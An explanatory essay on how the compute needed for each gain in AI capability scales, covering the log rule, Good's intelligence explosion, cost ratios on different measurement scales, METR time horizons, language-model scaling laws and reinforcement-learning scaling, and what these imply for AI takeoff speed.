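# How much more compute each step up in machine intelligence costs, and what that implies for the speed of AI takeoff

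## The question and the arithmetic behind it

AI developers have made their systems more capable largely by using more computation, and each further step in ability seems to need several times the computation of the step before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly equal to "the log of the resources" that go into training and running it, mainly computation and data. The base-ten log of a number rises by one each time the number is multiplied by ten, so the log of 1,000 is 3 and the log of 10,000 is 4. By Altman's rule, a developer must multiply the resources by the same factor for each additional unit of intelligence.

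The rule matters for takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term can also cover economic impact, but here it refers only to capability. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam describes a fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the pace matters for safety because capabilities may advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond.

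Sceptics and enthusiasts both rely on the log rule. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses it to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Altman accepts the same rule but concludes that investors will keep paying exponentially more if the economic value of each equal gain in intelligence rises steeply enough.

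The pattern also predates today's language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical records from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in each field. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day temperature forecasts, 6.7 points on a 100-point scale in the match between simulated and real proteins, and 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells at the oil company BP. The gains at BP cannot continue at that rate for long, since a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Programmers were also improving their methods while the machines grew faster, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better methods.

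### Compute, levels and cost ratios

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a task takes. AI developers use it to train models (training compute), run the trained models (inference compute) and test research ideas (experiment compute). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Measuring how much more compute each step in AI performance takes requires a scale with evenly spaced marks, such as a chess rating or an index built from many tests. A capability level is a point on such a scale, and adjacent levels are one fixed step apart. The compute ratio is the factor by which the compute needed rises from one level to the next. In the weather records of Thompson and colleagues, the ratio is 10 for a step of a third of a degree. The ratio must be stated with the step size, because a ratio of 10 for a whole step is equivalent to about 3.2 for half a step. For takeoff, it matters more whether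 the ratio stays the same as the levels rise, and that can depend on the scale chosen.

The supply depends on algorithms as well as hardware. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes algorithmic progress, in which better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method halves the operations needed to reach a given level of capability, a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute.

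This distinction is often missing from popular versions of the sceptical argument. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that models need exponentially more data for linear improvements, and that AI will therefore level off at around the ability of a very intelligent human. One reader replied that the measured scaling laws apply to a specific algorithm, so they are not evidence against finding a better one. The reply is correct, but a better algorithm may reduce the compute needed for every level by the same factor, in which case each level would still need several times as much compute as the one below it.

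### Good's argument

The idea of a runaway goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI. Ord uses the term to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

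Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, also guessed at its cost. Good thought that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, but a further "small percentage increase" would be enough to match the baby Newton and better. On this view, the cost ratio between steps falls sharply at the point where takeoff would begin. Good had no measurements behind either guess, and in the 1962 essay expected all this to happen in 1978.

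Later writers have focused more on the feedback than on how much compute each gain in intelligence requires. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010), assuming that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. A writer on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy objected that machine design may have diminishing returns, as chess does. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the log of current intelligence, then intelligence after a time T grows like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The writer found such returns "very plausible" for machine design but did not claim to know. This is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not rule one out.

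### Constant, rising and falling ratios

Suppose level 0 requires an amount of compute C, and each later level requires R times as much as the one before. If R is constant, level n requires C × Rⁿ, so the compute required grows exponentially with level. A developer with a given amount of compute can therefore reach level log(compute ÷ C) ÷ log R, which is Altman's rule with intelligence measured in levels.

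If the ratio rises, the compute required grows faster than exponentially. If the first step multiplies the compute by 10, the next by 20 and the next by 40, level 3 requires 8,000 times as much as level 0, compared with 1,000 times at a constant ratio of 10. If the ratio instead falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5, level 3 requires only 125 times as much as level 0.

Economists ordinarily assume a falling ratio. As Thompson and colleagues point out, economic theory usually takes output to follow a power law, rising as some fixed power of the input. Suppose that output rises as the square root of compute. Going from 1 unit of output to 2 then takes 4 times the compute, going from 2 to 3 takes 2.25 times, and going from 10 to 11 takes only 1.21 times. Returns still diminish, because each extra unit needs more additional operations than the last. But if a developer's compute grows exponentially, its output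 does too, whereas under the log rule its output would grow linearly. So a sceptic arguing for steady progress has to show that the ratio does not fall, not only that returns to compute diminish.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each level requires 10 times as much compute as the last and that a developer's hardware quadruples every year. The base-10 log of 4 is about 0.6, so AI gains about 0.6 levels a year. If better algorithms also triple the efficiency of that hardware every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year. The log of 12 is about 1.08, so AI gains about 1.08 levels a year, or one level roughly every eleven months. After five years, the developer has about a thousand times the hardware and about 250,000 times the effective compute, and its AI is between five and six levels higher.

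The growth figures are realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts annual growth at 5 times for the training compute of frontier language models and 2.5 times for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Spending has risen at similar rates, 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 data note in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The figure for algorithms is much less certain. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took the trend to be about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3 times. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher number for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that another model has already reached. One commenter there thought 60 was too high and 3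 too low. With 60 in place of 3, the pace in the example becomes about 2.4 levels a year.

If the developer got ten times the hardware overnight, then at a cost ratio of 10 its AI would rise by exactly one level once it had trained a model on the new machines. Effective compute would keep growing 12-fold a year from its new base, and AI would keep gaining 1.08 levels a year. Every later level would therefore arrive about eleven months earlier, but the time between levels would stay the same.

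In general, the number of levels gained per year equals the log of the yearly growth factor of effective compute, divided by the log of the ratio of compute required for one level to compute required for the level before. The total amount of compute does not affect this pace. If that ratio is constant, exponential growth of effective compute gives a steady pace, and the pace rises only if the growth rate rises. To double the pace in the example, the developer must square the growth factor, so that effective compute grows 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold.

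If some steps up in intelligence require a larger multiple of compute than others, the pace of progress changes even while effective compute grows steadily. The table shows how long each step takes when effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

| Cost ratio | First three ratios | Years for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10, 10, 10 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 |
| Rising | 10, 20, 40 | 0.93, 1.21, 1.48 |
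| Falling | 10, 5, 2.5 | 0.93, 0.65, 0.37 |

If the ratio falls, then, AI progress speeds up even if AI does nothing to help research. If the ratio rises, progress slows down unless something makes effective compute grow faster. Someone who saw only the first step could not tell which of the three cases applied.

Ord notes that AI progress could be dangerous without exploding. If research ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, with no change in the basic shape of the curve. In the example, if each level always takes 10 times as much effective compute as the one before, that means nearly eleven levels a year, and effective compute would have to grow about 62-billion-fold in twelve months. Hardware growing fourfold a year would supply almost none of this, so nearly all of it would have to come from better algorithms. Aschenbrenner's forecast is smaller. He thinks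 automated researchers could add five or more orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year, which in the example would be at least five levels, compared with one in the baseline. Naam thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest even to sustain itself.

Aschenbrenner and Naam could both accept a constant cost ratio and still disagree this widely, because they differ on how far AI can raise the growth rate of effective compute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed making such disputes testable by having each side write down its curve of returns on investment, so that others can see which historical observations would count against it. Drawing that curve for AI requires answering two questions. The first is what the cost ratio is, and whether it stays constant, rises or falls as AI moves through the human range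 and past it. The second is whether higher levels of AI raise the growth rate of effective compute or only add to its amount.

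## Whether the answer depends on how intelligence is measured

The cost ratio between one level and the next can be constant on one scale of ability, falling on a second and rising on a third, even when the machines and the compute are the same in each case. Chess makes this easy to see, because chess players already have a numerical rating. In the Elo system, a fixed difference in points means fixed odds of winning, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. Ord points out that Elo is only the logarithm of a more basic quantity. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors by their results against each other, gives every player a strength s. The odds that player A beats player B are the ratio of their strengths:

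odds that A beats B = s(A) ÷ s(B)

Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

The 400 and the constant merely keep the ratings close to those of an older chess system.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points to a chess program's Elo rating. Each 200-point gain multiplies its strength by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Ignoring draws, five successive versions of the program would look like this.

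| Compute | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of beating the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 32 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |

If compute grows exponentially, the Elo rating rises linearly, strength grows exponentially, and the winning rate levels off. Each 200-point gain in Elo requires 10 times the compute. Strength rises as the square root of compute, so each equal gain in strength requires a smaller multiple of compute than the one before, as it does under the economists' power law. Equal gains in the winning rate require increasingly large multiples. Going from 50 to 60 per cent takes 2.25 times the compute, while going from 80 to 90 per cent takes about 5 times.

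Some papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress in other fields. Ord objects that the chess progress could equally well be called exponential if it were measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Overall measures of AI have the same problem, and there is little agreement on which one is natural.

### How the main AI scales work

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, applies much the same mathematics to questions instead of opponents. Each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, and the chance of a right answer is

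1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve called the logistic. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, one unit more ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, two units to 88 and three to 95. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, which lets them compare students who sat different exams. If all the questions have the same slope, this is the Elo formula in different units, with the question as the opponent.

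The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, applies this formula to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single question and used the model's average score on it. They chose an S-curve as the simplest way to express that a benchmark's score rises roughly in line with capability, except when the test is far too hard or far too easy for the model.

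Raw benchmark scores make a poor scale because the same rise in score can reflect different gains in capability, depending on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. As Ho and colleagues explain, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale and reducing the slopes in proportion. Epoch AI therefore sets two values by convention, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

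The choice of formula affects whether progress looks linear, though neither convention does. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, we can define the model's strength S as e^C and the benchmark's strength T as e^D. The predicted score is then Sᵃ ÷ (Sᵃ + Tᵃ), which matches the original formula's prediction for every model and benchmark. Steady progress in C is exponential progress in S, and no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the ECI, though other things people care about need not be linear in it. That equal spacing comes from writing the formula with the difference C − D instead of the ratio S ÷ T.

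Even so, the index can reveal real regularities. Ho and colleagues estimated capability without assuming anything about compute, and found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the log of training compute. The relationship could have been curved, so this result is evidence about the models. If capability is measured by strength, however, the same result is a power law, and each equal step multiplies the required compute by a smaller factor than the last.

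The time horizon takes its units from outside the test results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took a minute, writing a script to convert data files took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades took eight hours. A model's time horizon h is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. For a task that takes people a time t, the chance of success is a logistic curve in

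β × (log h − log t)

where β is the slope. In item response theory, a question is hard if the test-takers get it wrong. Here a task is hard if it takes people a long time, however well the models do on it. The result is in minutes, so it has a true zero, and it makes sense to call one horizon twice another. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds. The company's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025, and over that period the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

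The ability term in the formula is the log of the horizon, so if a line of models gains ability at a steady pace, its horizon grows exponentially. The straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the log of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that about 5 ECI points matched one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which by this rule would double the horizon roughly every four months.

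Human working time is not an even scale of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this pattern will continue for longer tasks. Human time is also a poor guide to how hard some tasks are for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to simple spatial reasoning puzzles that are harder for AI than human times suggest, and to work that AI does quickly but would take people extremely long.

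An error that changes every time horizon by the same factor does not affect the estimated pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. If METR had timed people who were uniformly five times faster, every horizon would be a fifth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 makes the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which is 204 days instead of 207.

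Errors that grow along the scale are more serious, because they change the shape of the trend. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks available at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

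### Whether the log scale is the natural one

A defender of the log rule can argue that the log of effective compute is the best scale for intelligence because it gives a simpler description of progress than effective compute itself. As models improve, their scores on almost any benchmark follow an S-curve. These curves are symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the log of effective compute. On most benchmarks, models go from getting nearly every question wrong to getting nearly every question right within half an order of magnitude to two orders of magnitude, and about one on average. When the same curves are plotted against effective compute itself, they are lopsided, and the later ones are far wider than the earlier ones.

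The next step in the argument is a comparison with human IQ. A person's chance of answering a given IQ question correctly also rises with IQ along a roughly logistic curve, typically taking about 50 points to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. If the two sets of curves measure the same thing, an order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would then take 900 ÷ 50 = 18 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 36. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the central estimate would take 18 years to reach. An increase that large may also be impossible, because chips might have only about five orders of magnitude of improvement left before they meet a physical limit on the heat that computing must release, and better algorithms might add perhaps five more. The other eight would have to come from vastly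 more hardware and electricity.

Critics object that the curves reflect how people design benchmarks. People don't publish tests that models already pass, designers mix easy and hard problems so that a test stays useful for longer, and scores on any test with a maximum must flatten out near the top. They argue that the curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. One reply is that benchmark design does not explain why the curves are symmetrical and similar in width on a log scale but not on a linear one.

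The reply is reasonable, but its evidence is mostly scores plotted against dates. Converting the dates to orders of magnitude requires assuming that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Anything else that grew exponentially over the same years, such as spending on AI, would give equally tidy curves on a log scale. The widths are also not very similar, since they range from half an order of magnitude to two, a factor of four. They also depend on how widely designers choose to spread the difficulty of their problems.

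The conversion to IQ is even weaker, because it compares the curve for a whole benchmark with the curve for a single IQ question. A benchmark mixes problems of different difficulty, which makes its curve wider, so the true figure could be well above 50 points per order of magnitude. Direct tests suggest a lower figure. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives AI models IQ questions that are not available online, recorded a rise from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, which is below the bottom of the range if effective compute grew tenfold a year. Models are much better at some kinds of question than others, which may make a whole-test score rise more slowly than their ability on any one kind, but nobody has measured how large this effect is.

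A number like IQ 1000 also probably doesn't mean anything. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ score is mostly a measure of a person's rank among other people. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher. For an IQ of 200, the figure would be about one in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the number of people alive. No population is large enough for IQ 1000 to be a rank within it.

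Item response theory could extend the scale, since it needs only questions that some test-takers get right and others get wrong, and the test-takers could be AI systems. But going from a 10 per cent chance of success to a 90 per cent chance multiplies the odds by 81. If that takes 50 points, then 900 points multiply the odds by 81 eighteen times, or by about 10³⁴. No test could measure such a gap directly. Researchers would have to compare many intermediate systems on harder and harder questions, and the total would depend on the formula they used to combine the comparisons. The figure of 18 orders of magnitude is therefore mainly a restatement of the assumed exchange rate, and gives no independent reason to think that a machine far beyond human ability would need that much compute.

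### What survives a change of scale

Relabelling a scale does not change the order of the systems on it, when they arrived or how much compute they needed. If a company needed 30 times as much compute to build its second model as its first, that remains true whether the improvement is reported as 10 ECI points or as a fourfold increase in time horizon. Claims about the compute needed to match a named system or pass a named test are therefore safer than claims about compute per unit of intelligence.

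Switching to a different test can also change how models rank. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

Ord notes that many scales also agree on whether growth has a vertical asymptote, a date before which the measure passes every finite value. Suppose a measure of AI ability equals 1,000 divided by the number of days left until some date. It is 1 with 1,000 days left, 10 with 100 days left, 100 with 10 days left and 1,000 with one day left. Its base-ten log at those times is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The log rises far less, but each unit takes a tenth as long as the one before, so it too passes every finite value before the date arrives. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does,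 and shows that if one of them has a vertical asymptote, the other has one at the same date.

Under the log rule, exponential growth in effective compute therefore produces steady progress, but faster growth might not. If effective compute rose to infinity at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote), AI would pass every level before that date, even if each level needed ten times as much effective compute as the last. Ord does not expect any real system to reach infinity, and argues that even approaching an asymptote would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero.

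If a measure grows faster than exponentially but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, a change of scale can make its growth look exponential or even linear. For example, a measure that goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years is growing faster than any exponential. Its base-ten log goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth, and taking the log again gives a straight line. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about whether its progress was explosive, because they used different scales.

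The same progress can also go to infinity on one scale while staying finite on another that has a ceiling. Ord compares the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, with the percentage of answers a system gets right. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time fails once in 10 tasks on average. At 99 per cent it fails once in 100, and at 99.9 per cent once in 1,000. If the system becomes perfect on a certain date, its time between failures goes to infinity on that date, while its score reaches 100 per cent. The infinity comes from the choice of scale, not from anything strange in the machine. Ord likens this to the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description gave infinite values that later turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

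The time horizon resembles a time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean only that a model completes every task of the kind METR uses, however long the task is. Ord notes that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other models might do the same work with far less compute.

Effective compute could mislead in the same way. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited compute would be enough for excellence on problems without such a check. METR's November results give this doubt some support. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An asymptote in effective compute would therefore not guarantee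 one in general ability.

### What a step is worth

Even an intelligence scale with equal intervals would not show how much each interval matters. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job about 3 times in 100,000. Cutting its error rate tenfold, to 1 per cent, raises the success rate to 37 per cent. Another tenfold cut raises it to 90 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent. These cuts are equal on a log scale of error, but the first two turn a useless system into a dependable one, while the third adds only 9 percentage points.

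A step can also be worth little because a weaker model can get the same result more cheaply by trying many times. If a system solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and its user can easily recognise a correct answer, 50 independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A better model that succeeds half the time would need fewer attempts but would let the user do little that was previously impossible. If checking an answer is as hard as finding it, repeated attempts help far less, and the better model may be the only way to solve the problem.

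The value of a step also depends on how many tasks lie at the difficulty it reaches. Kwa and colleagues judge that, in their task set, the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take people about an hour. Doubling the time horizon from one hour to two therefore opens up a range of paid work, whereas going from 4 seconds to 8 adds no such projects. Further doublings may add more or less. METR cautions that an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks are tidier than most real work and need less background knowledge.

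Altman argues for continued investment on the grounds that each equal gain in intelligence is worth much more than the last, a claim the log rule neither supports nor refutes. For takeoff, the most important effect of each step is how much it speeds up AI research. One step might let AI systems run experiments without supervision and greatly raise the growth rate of effective compute, while the next step of the same size might add almost nothing. Researchers can look for this effect by tracking that growth rate, without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

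## Controlled experiments on language models

The cleanest measurements of how much more compute each step up in intelligence takes come from scaling experiments. Researchers train a family of AI models that differ only in size, amount of training data and compute, and fit a curve to the models' errors. A company's successive products also differ in their algorithms and the kind of training data, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from compute.

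Most of these experiments use language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every token that might come next. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ is about 20, and a loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations.

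### Scaling laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss falls as a small power of whichever resource is limiting, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data, and 0.050 for compute when it is divided well between the two. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network barely affected the loss.

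With a power of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) made this calculation well known. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable if the compute it needs grows faster than about the third power.

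Compute in this formula grows as a 20th power, not exponentially, so the scale again determines whether the compute ratio rises or falls with each step. Cutting the loss from 4 to 3 takes about 315 times the compute, from 3 to 2 about 3,300 times, and from 2 to 1 about a million times. The ratio therefore rises if the steps are equal cuts in loss. It falls if they are equal gains in Ord's accuracy, because the same numbers then come in the opposite order. It is constant only if each step cuts the loss by the same percentage.

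The formula of Kaplan and colleagues also has no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Even an ideal predictor can't know for certain how a stranger will finish a sentence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this irreducible part. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

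loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

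Later work corrected both studies. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula with its published values fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. Their own fit gives 1.82 for E, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement between the two original studies to Kaplan and colleagues using small models and not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also has no floor for the loss, which helps to explain why the two studies' compute exponents differ.

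If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ ÷ (α + β). This exponent is 0.155 with the original estimates and 0.178 with the corrected ones, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 to 90 times as much compute. The table applies the corrected values to a model whose loss starts 1 above the floor.

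| Compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.82 | |
| 49 | 0.50 | 2.32 | 18% |
| 2,400 | 0.25 | 2.07 | 11% |
| 118,000 | 0.125 | 1.94 | 6% |

Each halving of the avoidable loss takes the same multiple of compute, while each equal multiple of compute cuts the total loss by a smaller percentage than the last. The avoidable loss is the better measure of ability, since no amount of intelligence would remove the rest. Hoffmann and colleagues' curve bends away from a power law because the total loss is approaching a floor. *The Scaling Paradox* points out this bend but treats it as even worse scaling. A millionfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by a factor of about 9 to 12, instead of the factor of 2 in Ord's calculation.

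Researchers, however, infer the floor from the curve rather than observing it directly, and two fits to largely the same data put it at 1.69 and 1.82. A model with a loss of 1.90 would be 0.21 above the floor by the first estimate and 0.08 above by the second. We can therefore learn much less from these experiments about how much avoidable error remains in the best models than about how fast small models improve.

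### From loss to ability

A small change in a language model's prediction error can go with a large change in how often its answers are right, which is what users care about. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as an earlier 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, but on about four times as much data. On most kinds of text, Chinchilla's prediction error was only 3 to 6 per cent lower than Gopher's. But it answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was more than 7 percentage points better than Gopher.

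Other tests gave more discouraging figures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *Scaling AI* (2023) that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent. By extrapolation, a billion-dollar model would reach only 80 per cent and a trillion-dollar model 90. But record pass rates were already higher than both figures, because users had found better ways of applying existing models. The projection was a reasonable estimate of the effect of compute alone on one kind of model used in one way, but it was a poor forecast of AI performance because it left out improvements in how models are used.

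Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fitted an S-curve relating MMLU scores to loss. They calculated each model's loss from its size and amount of training data, using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, rather than measuring it. The fit therefore tests whether scores follow the formula's predictions, and any ability a model gained in another way counts as noise.

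The experiments also included tasks that require up to five correct answers in a row. As with the 100-step job described earlier, success on the whole task stays low and then rises rapidly, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

A model can also gain a skill suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens drops from 4 to nearly 0, its average loss falls by only about 0.0004, too little to notice on a chart. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why tiny differences in loss might correspond to large differences in capability. If a model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, the average can follow a smooth power law even though each skill appears abruptly.

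Because of both effects, the compute needed for a particular ability cannot be read off the loss curve. The effects do not show that returns improve overall, because the averaging can also hide thousands of further skills that are too rare to be worth much, and an S-curve levels off after its steep middle section.

### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. RL also teaches models to reason for longer at run time, writing out pages of working before they answer.

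In September 2024, OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed that scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose by nearly equal amounts each time reinforcement learning (RL) compute or run-time compute was multiplied by the same factor. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that going from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times the run-time compute. The RL line was half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart, which continued through the training of o3, fit this estimate fairly well, with scores rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

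Going from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, which is four doublings. Each doubling therefore took about 3.2 times the run-time compute or 10 times the RL compute.

At these rates, scaling up RL added little to total training compute only because developers had started with so little of it. Ord gives the example of a company that raises its RL compute from 1 per cent to 10 per cent of the compute it used for pre-training, the initial training to predict text. That tenfold increase adds about 9 per cent to the total. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the RL compute, and concluded in November 2025 that RL would stop providing gains for little extra compute after one or two more jumps.

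The figure of one million depends on rough conversions, first from pre-training compute to run-time compute and then to RL compute. Overall progress has continued since Ord wrote, but public evidence does not show how much came from more RL compute and how much from better methods.

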